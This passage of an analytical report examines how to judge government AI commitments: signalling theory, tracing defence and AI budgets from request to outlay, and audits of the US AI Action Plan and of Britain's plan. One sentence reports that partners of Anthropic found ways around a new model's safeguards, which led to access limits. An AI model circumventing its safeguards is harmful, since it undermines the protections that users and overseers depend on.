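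Quek ran controlled experiments to test how credible each kind of signal was at different levels of cost. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. For reducible costs, however, even a low cost improved credibility. If governments judge each other in the same way, a small pilot programme or a mildly embarrassing pledge adds no credibility to plain talk. They may well not, because a foreign ministry has far more information to go on than a participant in an experiment.

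Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds to AI in a 2023 paper for CSET. They count licensing requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, continuing verification of AI systems as an installment cost, and investment in interpretable AI models as a reducible cost. They also count public statements of AI policy as a way of tying hands, which supports the objection, because a strategy paper is such a statement. Whether a particular paper ties a government's hands depends on whether an audience could tell that the government had broken its word and would punish it for doing so.

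"Winning the race" does badly on that test. There is no finishing line, so no critic can name the day the president failed to reach it. Trump could plan chip sales to China, which critics thought a bad way to win, and still keep talking about winning. Britain's promise of a twentyfold increase in computing by 2030 has no more legal force, but it constrains the government somewhat more because anyone will be able to compare the figures in 2030. So a specific promise with a date deserves some weight even when it isn't legally binding, while a race frame deserves very little.

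A costly, sincere signal can still stop being true. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Standard models of signalling assume that a government has a fixed "type", a set of intentions that others can't observe directly but that the signal reveals. Patell and Guest point out that new people take over and those already in office change their minds, which they call the type shift problem. Rivals may therefore not be convinced by a signal that they would rightly believe if intentions were fixed. Order 14110 is a good example, since its disappearance can be explained without doubting Biden's sincerity.

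Patell and Guest add that a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a government that has gained an overwhelming advantage from AI. A government with aggressive plans could promise restraint, wait until it had that advantage, and then break its word. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. They discuss promises of restraint, but a government could also change its mind about a promise to race. Anyone who records the six answers for a provision should therefore also record who was in office when the government made the commitment, and review the answers when those people leave.

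## Tracing money from announcement to spending

The money a government announces for an AI programme can shrink or disappear before the government spends any of it. News reports often use "spending" for promises, budget requests and actual payments alike, so the first thing to find out about any figure is which of these it describes.

### Six stages and the documents that prove them

American federal money is relatively easy to follow, because Congress has to approve it in public.

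| Stage | What has happened | Where to find proof |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | An official has named a sum | A speech or press release |
| Request | The president has asked Congress for the money | The annual budget and its supporting tables |
| Authorisation | Congress has approved the programme and usually suggested a sum | An authorisation act, such as the yearly one for defence |
| Appropriation | Congress has given legal permission to spend | An appropriations act |
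| Obligation | An agency has committed itself to pay | A signed contract or grant, or the government's USAspending database |
| Outlay | The Treasury has paid | Treasury statements and agency accounts |

An agency can't spend money on an authorisation alone; it also needs an appropriation. The two are easy to confuse because Congress passes both as laws with dollar figures, but one can exceed an agency's request while the other falls below it. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for members of Congress, reported in September that the House had proposed authorising $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon wanted for selected weapon systems, while the House Appropriations Committee had proposed providing $3.2 billion less.

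In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress provided money for chip factories directly, but for most scientific research it only authorised increases. It authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal year 2024 and then appropriated about $9.1 billion. SCSP (2024), a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, complained that the act remained underfunded. Spending fell even further short of the $16 billion that Schmidt's earlier national commission had recommended for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. The government spent roughly $3.3 billion, about a fifth of that, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

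Congress also has a short cut called budget reconciliation, which matters a great deal for the Pentagon's AI plans. It lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by a simple majority, while ordinary appropriations in practice need 60 votes out of 100. Budget documents call the resulting money "mandatory" and ordinary appropriations "discretionary". (The labels mislead. "Mandatory" here means only that the money comes from some law other than the annual appropriations acts.)

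Reconciliation money is harder to trace. The Congressional Research Service notes that when Congress used reconciliation to fund defence in 2025, it funded both broad purposes and specific weapons, without the usual explanatory statement tying each sum to a budget line. The money was also slow to turn into contracts. Defense Daily's *Concerns Raised At SASC Hearing On Unobligated Reconciliation Funds* reports that senators complained in July 2026 that the Pentagon had yet to obligate most of the law's $153 billion. The White House had suggested that $119.3 billion of it would be spent in the fiscal year ending that September.

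The government may pay for work years after it signs the contract. The Pentagon normally has two years to obligate its research money and another five to pay the bills, so low outlays in a programme's first year don't mean that it has failed.

### The Warfare Group's 24,070 percent

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a Pentagon office for drones and the software that lets them work together. It took over in 2025 from Replicator, a Biden-era program to buy thousands of cheap drones. Officials have revealed little about what the group has put into service.

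The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion. The increase is

(54,600 − 225.9) / 225.9 = 240.7

or about 24,070 percent, which makes the request 242 times the previous year's budget. If Congress had provided that money, it would be among the best evidence anywhere that a government was mobilising for military AI.

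Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that the Pentagon asked for $1 billion as ordinary discretionary money and put the other $53.6 billion, or 98 percent, in a reconciliation bill that did not yet exist. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) lists the larger sum under "Drone Dominance" in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Someone who searched budget tables only for the group's name might therefore miss most of its money.

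The overview also shows what the $53.6 billion was for:

| Part of the request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against other people's drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics | 13.5 |
| Software and controls for machines that work together | 4.5 |
| Personnel, training and exercises | 4.3 |

The software line, which is closest to what most people mean by AI, is 8 percent of the total. Some of the machines on the other lines will also have AI in them, but the table doesn't show how much.

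There are two other reasons to be careful with the 24,070 percent figure. It compares a request with money the group received, and it may also compare several years of funding with one. The department calls the $53.6 billion a "multi-year investment", although its table lists the money under 2027. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters that one attraction of reconciliation was flexibility about when to obligate the funds. If the Pentagon spread the $53.6 billion evenly over four years (a hypothetical schedule), the group would have $14.4 billion in the first year, including the ordinary $1 billion, or 64 times its 2026 budget.

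The starting point was also unusually low. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), the Pentagon requested about $75 billion for all drones and related systems for fiscal 2027. The year before, it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones. If those categories are comparable, the total request was about four and a half times the previous year's, which is still an enormous increase. But much of the 242-fold jump comes from routing the money through an office that had been tiny.

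### What Congress had enacted by December 2026

On December 5, 2026, two months into the fiscal year, Congress had enacted neither a full-year defence appropriation nor the reconciliation bill.

| Step | Money for the Warfare Group |
|---|---|
| Pentagon request, April | $54.6 billion |
| House committee's bill, June | $1 billion |
| Senate committee's draft, November | An "additional" $3 billion |
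| Full-year appropriation | None yet |
| Reconciliation | None |

The House figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee, which approved the bill on a party-line vote. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that committee members called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate figure comes from *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its draft. The summary gets the group's name slightly wrong ("Working Group"). It also says the drone money is spread across the military services, so tracing it in the final tables will take time.

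The senators moved nearly $69 billion of the Pentagon's mandatory request into the ordinary budget, where they thought funding would be more predictable. Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system, got $9.4 billion of its $17.5 billion mandatory request, but the Warfare Group got only $3 billion of its $53.6 billion.

Meanwhile the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly keeps funding at the previous year's level. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), from the law firm Akin, says it expires on December 11. At the 2026 rate, the Warfare Group would receive about $45 million for the 72 days from October 1 to that date. A stopgap also normally stops the Pentagon from starting new programmes. The White House was already preparing for another stopgap, to last until March 31, and had asked for exceptions to the old funding levels.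 Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists submarines, munitions, a new battleship and Golden Dome among the exceptions.

The reconciliation bill's prospects had been poor for months. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reported in October that the House's budget plan allowed only $60 billion for defence, mainly for munitions and current conflicts, while the Pentagon wanted $350 billion. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised to press on regardless of the midterm results. Then the Democrats won both chambers, so a bill designed to pass with Republican votes alone had to pass by early January. On December 5 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said that reconciliation was no longer the path for the following year, though he still hoped to reach the full defence total through "different vehicles", according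 to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

As of early December, the Pentagon had asked for $54.6 billion and Congress had not enacted the increase. The House committee's figure would still more than quadruple the group's budget if it became law. The Senate's figure would raise the budget to nearly 18 times its 2026 level if the $3 billion is added to the $1 billion in the original request, as the word "additional" suggests. Either increase would be remarkable for a government office, but the resulting budget would be a small fraction of the $54.6 billion requested.

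The $1 billion is arguably better evidence of the Pentagon's priorities than the $53.6 billion. In the ordinary budget, more money for drones usually means less for something else, whereas the reconciliation money was to be additional. The Pentagon may still have to make that trade-off. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, was prepared to give up some expensive conventional weapons to protect the drone budget. If a later budget includes those cuts, they will be far stronger evidence of commitment than the request for extra money.

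### Tianjin's $15 billion

In 2018 the Chinese city of Tianjin announced a fund of about $15 billion for its AI industry. American commentators compared this with U.S. federal spending on AI research, and a single city appeared to be far outspending the United States.

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, examined the comparison. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019), in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, concluded that it was likely to mislead for four reasons:

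- The American figure was for one year, and the Tianjin figure apparently wasn't.
- The American money was for research and development. The fund was for an industry, which also needs offices, factories and sales staff.
- The American money came from the national government and Tianjin's did not appear to. The proper comparison would be with American states and cities.
- Tianjin had announced a sum. It had not, so far as anyone could tell, paid it out.

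A second report, *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), explains why a fund's announced size can differ so much from its spending. Many Chinese public funds are what officials call government guiding funds. A city or ministry sets a target, contributes part of the money and looks for other investors to supply the rest. Managers then buy shares in companies, sometimes through other funds. The report found that guiding funds seem to have trouble reaching their targets, and that even those that do may take many years to invest the money. The companies can spend what they receive on any part of their business. If they prosper, the government may get its money back, which doesn't happen with a research grant.

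City officials also have a reason to exaggerate. According to an analysis quoted by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, local authorities raising funds for Made in China 2025, an earlier industrial plan, "clearly tend to overstate" what they have collected, to show Beijing that they are complying. The analysis also found that they often deploy much less than they pledged. It covers industrial funds in general, so it doesn't prove that Tianjin exaggerated, but it is a reason not to take the announced figure on trust.

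To put such a fund on the same basis as a yearly research budget, multiply the announced sum by the share actually raised, by the government's part of that, and by the part that goes on AI research. Then divide by the number of years. Nobody has published these shares for Tianjin, so both columns below rest on invented assumptions:

| | Generous assumptions | Sceptical assumptions |
|---|---|---|
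| Announced fund | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Share actually raised | 100% | 60% |
| Government's share of that | 100% | 30% |
| Share spent on AI research | 100% | 25% |
| Years | 5 | 10 |
| Comparable sum per year | $3 billion | $68 million |

For the United States, Colvin and colleagues cite a federal budget estimate for fiscal 2020 of $654.4 million in the main AI category and $319.1 million for AI work filed under other headings, for a total of $973.5 million. Tianjin spends three times as much as Washington on the generous assumptions and 7 percent as much on the sceptical ones. The announcement doesn't show which is closer to the truth, so it isn't evidence of who was ahead. If the comparison is only between national governments, Tianjin's own contribution doesn't count.

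The researchers found $138 million of Chinese central government spending on non-defence AI research in 2018 that was at least partly comparable with American figures. This is a lower bound and far from a national total. The two programmes with usable data on their whole portfolios accounted for only about a tenth of China's public non-defence research spending, and the researchers thought the rest too opaque to estimate. The $138 million also isn't all annual spending, because its largest item, $82 million, comes from the budget of a programme whose projects last three to five years.

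CSET provisionally estimated that China was probably not dramatically outspending the United States on AI research. It put guiding funds' investment in private AI companies at a few billion dollars a year at most. American officials had used much larger numbers. South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* recalls that in 2018 an American general, VeraLinn Jamieson, projected total Chinese spending on AI systems of at least $70 billion by 2020. Total spending on AI systems may well cover much more than public research, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other, but someone could easily choose whichever one suits their argument.

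### Stargate and InvestAI

Some of the largest sums that politicians announce come mostly from outside the government. On January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, $100 billion of it immediately.

None of this was a federal appropriation, so the evidence would be in private loan agreements, leases, chip orders and company accounts rather than the federal budget. Spread evenly over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year, more than the $109 billion that CSIS gives for all private AI investment in the United States in 2024. That alone was a good reason to ask where the money would come from. Part of the plan also predated the announcement. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said at the event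 that the first data centres were already going up in Texas.

The Stargate announcement adds nothing to a tally of government spending on AI. Trump did offer help with electricity supplies, including emergency declarations, which is a government action worth recording. The data centres also add to American capacity, whoever pays for them.

The European Union's headline figure is harder to classify because it mixes public and private money. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion. Companies and investors had said they would set aside €150 billion of this over five years. The initiative was to add the other €50 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The first EU contributions were to come from existing programmes, such as the research fund Horizon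 Europe, so some of the money would have existed without the announcement.

If the €50 billion also ran for five years and were all public, the public part would be €10 billion a year, one twentieth of the headline figure. The new public money would be less than that. The word "mobilise" in any such announcement is a warning sign, because it generally covers private investment that officials hope to attract as well as money they control.

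### What budget data miss

Tracing every public dollar correctly still gives an incomplete figure for AI, partly because much of the money sits inside larger programmes. A budget line for a fighter aircraft can include the software that helps to fly it without showing how much that software costs. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports that the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request was its first to give autonomy a separate category. A chart of that category would rise from nothing to $13.4 billion in one year, though the Pentagon had been paying for drones for decades.

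Definitions make as much difference as accounting. Colvin and colleagues searched the descriptions of one group of Chinese research programmes for words related to AI and found 61 projects. When they applied the American government's definition, only 11 were mainly about AI. CSET had counted self-described AI projects. For the three programmes that both teams studied, CSET's total was $211 million to $452 million, while Colvin and colleagues' was $138 million. Both methods are defensible, but anyone who compares a broad count for China with a narrow one for the United States will find an alarming gap partly because the definitions differ. The American estimate also depends on what is counted, since including AI work filed under other headings raises it by almost half.

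Classified spending is harder to trace. The Pentagon's mandatory request for 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, with a paragraph on what it would buy, and $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", with almost no explanation. The Department of War says the deterrence money would "accelerate disruptive capabilities" and that details are available at a higher classification. Outsiders can confirm the size of that request and later check whether Congress granted it, but they may never learn what the money was for. Other classified programmes may not appear under a recognisable name. China publishes far less about its military budget, so the missing part is probably larger there, and adjusting the public figures cannot recover it.

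## Checking whether promised steps were carried out

An agency may receive its funding and still not do what it promised. Many steps in a strategy paper, such as publishing guidance or holding meetings, need little money anyway. In an implementation audit, someone lists everything the government said it would do and looks for public evidence that each step was carried out.

### How an audit works

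1. List the provisions and split any that contain more than one task. The American AI Action Plan has a single bullet point on the Federal Trade Commission, for example, that recommends reviewing both old investigations and final orders. The commission could easily do one without the other.
2. Decide what will count as evidence before looking for any. A published rule or a signed lease should count. A press release that calls a task complete without showing the result probably shouldn't.
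3. Search agency websites, official journals, contract databases and the news, and note where and when, so that someone else can repeat the search.
4. Give each item a status, using written definitions. "Partly done" needs one most of all, because it can describe anything from a first meeting to a nearly finished programme.
5. Report separately the items that nobody could confirm. An item is publicly verifiable if an outsider can inspect the evidence for it and needn't take the government's word.

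CSET's list of the Action Plan's provisions, last updated in November 2025, helps with the first step but doesn't record whether any office has acted.

### Stanford's audits of American orders

Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and their colleagues have audited American AI policy for several years. Their 2022 report, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, covered two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They searched for evidence across more than 200 federal agencies and could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. Of the agencies they examined, 88 percent had not provided a plan identifying their powers to regulate AI, and roughly half or more had not filed a list of their AI uses.

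All three instruments had the force of law, so the results suggest that even a binding order isn't proof that its steps were carried out. A lack of publicity probably doesn't explain the gaps, because much of the missing material was paperwork that agencies were supposed to make public.

The same group then followed Biden's Executive Order 14110 from the start. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* divides the order into 150 requirements and gives each one of three statuses. "Implemented" means there is enough public evidence of full implementation. "In progress" covers partial completion, unclear progress and ongoing duties. "Not verifiably implemented" means the researchers found no conclusive public evidence. The researchers could learn of a step from a White House fact sheet, but they required other evidence before marking it as implemented.

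At 90 days, the White House claimed that 21 requirements were complete, but researchers had confirmed only 11 of them, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. At 180 days, the White House said that agencies had completed all 69 requirements due by then. The researchers confirmed 49 of these (71 percent), judged 11 to be in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the remaining nine.

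The implementation rate also depends on which items are counted. By the 180-day mark, the government had implemented 54 of the 150 requirements, or 36 percent, but many of the others weren't due yet. For the same date, the White House claimed 100 percent implementation, while a check of the items that were due found 71 percent.

A third audit, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), covered fewer requirements but more agencies. It examined whether 266 agencies had appointed chief AI officers, published plans for complying with the Biden administration's rules on using AI, and asked for money to do so. Among large agencies, 86 percent had filed a compliance plan or a statement about their use of AI. Only 12 percent of agencies had published the plans required by one of the earlier orders.

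This was a real improvement, although the two percentages cover different groups. The 86 percent figure covers only the 35 large agencies. Of all 266 agencies, just 55 (21 percent) had published a plan or statement.

An agency can also appoint a chief AI officer without committing much to the work. Of the publicly named chief AI officers, 89 percent already had another main job, such as chief information officer. Sixty-five percent of agencies did not specifically request money for AI in their fiscal 2025 budget papers, though the researchers say budget uncertainty may have been part of the reason.

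### Why the Action Plan has 103 recommendations, or 90, or 150

The White House said in July 2025 that its AI Action Plan contained "over 90" federal policy actions. Trade publications still repeat that figure, as in GovCIO's *One Year Later*. The think tank that has audited the plan counts 103 recommendations.

Anyone can reproduce the larger number from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy of the plan. It has 103 bullet points under its "Recommended Policy Actions" headings, with 58 on innovation, 29 on infrastructure and 16 on diplomacy and security. One, about building evaluations of AI for national security, appears twice in the same words, so only 102 are distinct.

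The two figures are consistent, since 103 is over 90. The White House may have rounded down or merged overlapping items. Curl sorted the plan's actions by agency and reached a total of about 125 to 150, depending on how one counts collaborations. A proposed AI hackathon, for instance, appears under five agencies in Curl's list. All of these are reasonable ways to count, but the meaning of "half the plan is done" depends on which one is used.

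### Four scores from one audit

The audit is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It covers the public record up to August 27, 2026, thirteen months after the plan came out, and sorts the 103 recommendations like this:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 |
| Partially implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

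These results support several headlines:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count only completed outputs | 7 of 103 | 7% |
| Count partial implementation as well | 61 of 103 | 59% |
| Count completed outputs, leaving out what nobody could verify | 7 of 70 | 10% |
| Count partial implementation as well, with the same omission | 61 of 70 | 87% |

The 7 percent figure shows how much of the plan is finished. The 59 percent figure is better for judging whether agencies have made a serious start, and the Wilson Center relies on it to say that a majority of the recommendations have made progress. But 54 of the 61 recommendations it counts are only partially implemented, and the article doesn't define that term the way Stanford defined its statuses, so the figure is much weaker evidence of progress than it appears.

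The scores out of 70 are harder to justify because the 33 recommendations left out probably differ from the other 70. Some may be steps that nobody has taken. Others call for work that is secret by nature, such as collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

A range describes the plan's progress better than a single score, because the status of 33 items is hidden. If agencies had completed none of the 33 by late August, the plan would have been 7 percent complete. Even if they had completed all of them, the total would have been 40 of 103, or 39 percent, which is still well under half.

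The Wilson Center's article praises the plan's approach and attributes the lack of finished infrastructure to the general difficulty of building things in America. Its count of only seven completed items is therefore less likely to be the result of overly strict counting than the same count from critics who wanted the plan to fail.

This 7 percent and Stanford's 71 percent measure different things, so they don't show that Trump's officials were ten times less diligent than Biden's. Stanford checked legal requirements whose deadlines had passed. The Action Plan is not formally binding, as Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) of the law firm Latham & Watkins point out, and most of its recommendations have no deadline. Still, the White House (2025) describes the plan's contents in its introduction as "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver", so it is fair to ask whether it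 did.

### Outputs and outcomes

The seven completed items are outputs, meaning things an agency issues or sets up. An outcome is the change the output was meant to bring about. An agency can often produce an output by itself in a few months, but an outcome may depend on builders, utilities, companies or foreign governments.

Data centres on federal land show how far a promised step can be from completion. The Action Plan recommended making this land available for them. The Department of Energy chose four sites for a first round, including the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. In July 2026 the department's nuclear security agency picked the engineering company Amentum as the developer there. According to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026), this allowed Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a data centre with two gigawatts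 of its own generating capacity. Amentum did not yet have the lease or the permits.

Eight days later, the U.S. Department of Energy published *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), about a former uranium enrichment site at Paducah, Kentucky. UA.News' *US announces $100 billion AI energy hub in Kentucky* describes $100 billion of private investment and a 1.8-gigawatt data centre, with new gas plants and batteries to power it. The developers plan to open the complex in phases through 2032.

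News coverage up to early December 2026 reported no finished AI data centre on any of the federal sites. That isn't surprising so soon, but a lack of electricity may delay the projects further. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* assessed 31 candidate sites and found that nearly all the federal ones lack the generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data centre. Supplying the power would cost about as much as building the data centre. Choosing a site is a necessary step, but both the power supply and the data centre must still be paid for and built.

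The government has moved faster on exports. The plan recommended a programme to help American companies sell complete packages of AI technology abroad, from chips to applications. In July 2026 the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications. When the Wilson Center closed its audit in August, the Commerce Department had not named any packages, and the government had not publicly committed federal finance to one.

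That changed in mid-November, when the department selected 33 consortia. (The programme now has "SI" in its name instead of "AI", following Trump's renaming order.) Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* notes that 19 companies lead the 33 groups, some leading several. American officials help the winners market their packages to foreign buyers, and the winners' export applications get priority, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. They don't get a contract. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes the selected packages as a "menu" for foreign buyers, which fits an output, since those buyers still have to decide whether to buy.

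Later that month the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced an agreement to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. To count this as the programme's first success, an auditor would need evidence that one of the 33 consortia was making the sale, and preferably that the programme had helped. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned in June that the programme could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. In that case, even a long list of signed contracts would be weak evidence of what the government had achieved.

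The Wilson Center's audit contains several similar cases. The right-hand column below suggests what a later audit could look for:

| Area | What agencies had produced by August 2026 | What would show results |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Two data centre projects in FAST-41, a federal scheme for coordinating permits | Shorter waits for permits |
| Power grid | A $1.9 billion funding offer for better transmission lines, and an order to six grid operators to justify or reform their connection rules | New capacity and faster connections |
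| Government purchasing | A set of purchasing tools and negotiated agreements with AI suppliers | Better purchases at lower cost |
| Testing AI models | Published evaluations of several Chinese models | Agencies using the findings in their decisions |

There is already some discouraging evidence on purchasing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from the AI they had bought. One was the General Services Administration, which runs the purchasing tools.

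The National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power and data, has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. These figures measure use of the programme, not whether it has led to better research, which few audits of this kind could determine. The plan also called for a financial market in which small users could buy computing power more flexibly, but the Wilson Center found that the government had not created one.

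### Britain's 38 out of 50

The British government reviewed its own progress in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), published a year after the original plan of the same name. It reported meeting 38 of the original plan's 50 actions.

Many of the achievements it describes are launches, funding commitments and designations. For instance, the government has designated five AI Growth Zones, areas where it wants data centres built faster. In the foreword, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, says that Britain has "moved decisively from ambition to delivery". A few pages later, the list of remaining work includes taking the Growth Zones "from designation to delivery". Both statements can be true if the first is about the plan as a whole and the second about its data centres, but someone who read only the foreword would be misled about the Growth Zones.

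The trade association techUK was pleased with the update but saw the same problem. Its *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) notes that many of the actions closest to real-world impact were still in progress, including taking AI pilots nationwide and helping small businesses adopt the technology. If most of these are among the 12 unmet actions, the last quarter of the plan will be much harder than the first three.

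The update does include some results beyond paperwork. A third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, or 2.4 million scans, now involve AI. The government has also switched on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and committed £2 billion towards the promised twentyfold expansion of public computing.

A government's report on itself has some value, since nobody has better access to the facts. The UK government also has a public dashboard that shows progress on each action, which makes it easier for outsiders to check. But the government decides both what counts as "met" and whether each action qualifies.

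Stanford's work gives a rough idea of how much outside checking can matter. If outsiders could confirm British claims at the same rate as the White House's claims after 180 days, the British count would fall from 38 to 27, or 54 percent of the plan. We have no particular reason to expect the same rate in another country, so this calculation only illustrates how sensitive the British figure is to outside checking.

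In most of the European Union, an outsider would have less information for checking whether promised steps were carried out. OECD's *Tracking Europe's progress on AI* reports that 24 of the 27 member states have national AI strategies, but fewer than half have a dedicated budget for them, and only a minority publish evaluations or track progress against measurable indicators. OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* explains that these findings come from a survey of governments and interviews with policymakers in 2024. They too are therefore largely self-reported.

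### Work that began before the plan

Governments often credit a new plan with work that was already under way. For example, the US Department of Energy had identified 16 possible data centre sites in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan recommended finding such sites. That search can't be a result of the plan, though the later leases and construction may partly be.

The National AI Research Resource pilot also predates the Action Plan. It began in January 2024, under Biden, and the plan refers to it as an existing programme. Some of the 600 research teams will therefore have received their computing time before the plan existed. In Britain, the previous government announced Isambard-AI in 2023, well over a year before the plan that now lists it among its achievements.

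The simplest check is to compare the date of the plan with the date of the first public step towards each item. If the work began before the plan, an auditor can then check whether it became faster or larger afterwards. A plan deserves some credit for expanding a programme that might otherwise have declined, but showing that expansion requires figures from before and after.

Older policies can also make a recommendation look finished when it isn't. Since 2024, a federal framework has required laboratories with government funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that attest to screening their orders. The screening is meant to make the ingredients of a dangerous virus harder to obtain. But the Action Plan's recommendation on DNA screening calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and the Wilson Center found no new government-wide rule that provides it.

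### Easy items, hidden items and missing ones

An audit that counts every item equally will overstate a government's progress if it does the easy things first. One of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations is to hold meetings about AI evaluations at least twice a year, while another includes reforming the country's power markets. The Wilson Center observes that the record is strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document.

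Counting every recommendation equally also hides big changes. Choosing the 33 export consortia was among the most visible steps in carrying out the plan since August. If the related recommendation moved to "completed" as a result, the completed total would rise from 7 to 8, an increase of one percentage point.

An auditor can pick out the few items that matter most to the question, before looking at their status, and report them separately. This is simpler than giving each item a weight. Weights would help in principle, but people would argue about them, and an auditor could adjust them to get a preferred result. Someone interested in an arms race might choose the recommendations on new export controls for chipmaking components and on the military's access to computing power in an emergency, but leave out the one on clarifying the tax treatment of AI courses.

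When nobody can verify a step, it helps to ask whether it would have left a public trace if officials had taken it. Treasury tax guidance for employers would, because employers need to read it, and so would a rule that binds every federally funded laboratory, because the laboratories need to know about it. If a thorough search finds no trace of such a step, it probably hasn't happened. But an outsider would expect to find no trace of an intelligence assessment of foreign AI projects even if it had been done, so finding none is little evidence that it wasn't.

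Evidence can also appear late. An agency might finish a task in March and publish the result in June, which may partly explain why Stanford confirmed a larger share of the White House's claims at 180 days than at 90. Repeating the search after a few months is an easy way to find out which results were just published late.

Finally, an audit of promised steps misses anything else a government does. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily limited non-US persons' access to a new Anthropic model, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. The Action Plan didn't recommend controlling a particular American model in this way, so the restriction doesn't affect the score. White House fact sheets on Biden's order had the opposite problem. Stanford HAI found that they listed as completed some activities that didn't directly correspond to any of the order's requirements.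 Such activities may be real and belong in an account of what the government did, but they don't count as carrying out the steps it promised.

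## Reading China's national AI plans

The six questions for sorting provisions work badly on Chinese plans. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a plan for spreading AI through the economy that most people call AI Plus. It contains pages of things to "accelerate", "promote" and "encourage", from AI chips to elder care, mostly without assigning them to anyone. The section on implementation names one body, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, to coordinate the work. The section's only instruction to everyone else is that all regions and departments "shall" adapt the plan to local conditions and get results. The plan sets three target years but includes no sums of money.

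Under the four classes, nearly all of this counts as aims, apart from one order so broad that hardly anyone could disobey it. A reader would be right to expect little from it if an American agency had published it, since American drafters try to put a policy's force into its text. The force of a Chinese plan depends largely on what officials think their superiors will reward. After an earlier Chinese plan of the same kind, cities set up investment funds, universities opened AI research centres, and most provinces wrote their own AI plans.

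### Call and response

Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, describes such plans as a "call and response" between the leadership and everybody below it. (Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.) The account breaks down into five steps:

1. The top leadership publishes a plan that marks a technology as a priority. It opens with a grand goal and then lists hundreds of things that might help.
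2. Officials see a career opportunity. They can expect better performance marks and faster promotion if they do something, almost anything, to advance the technology.
3. Ministries and provinces write narrower plans for their own industry or region.
4. Local officials start projects with the tools they control, such as subsidies, public contracts and trials of new products.
5. Companies and private investors move in, hoping to profit from the subsidies and the new demand.

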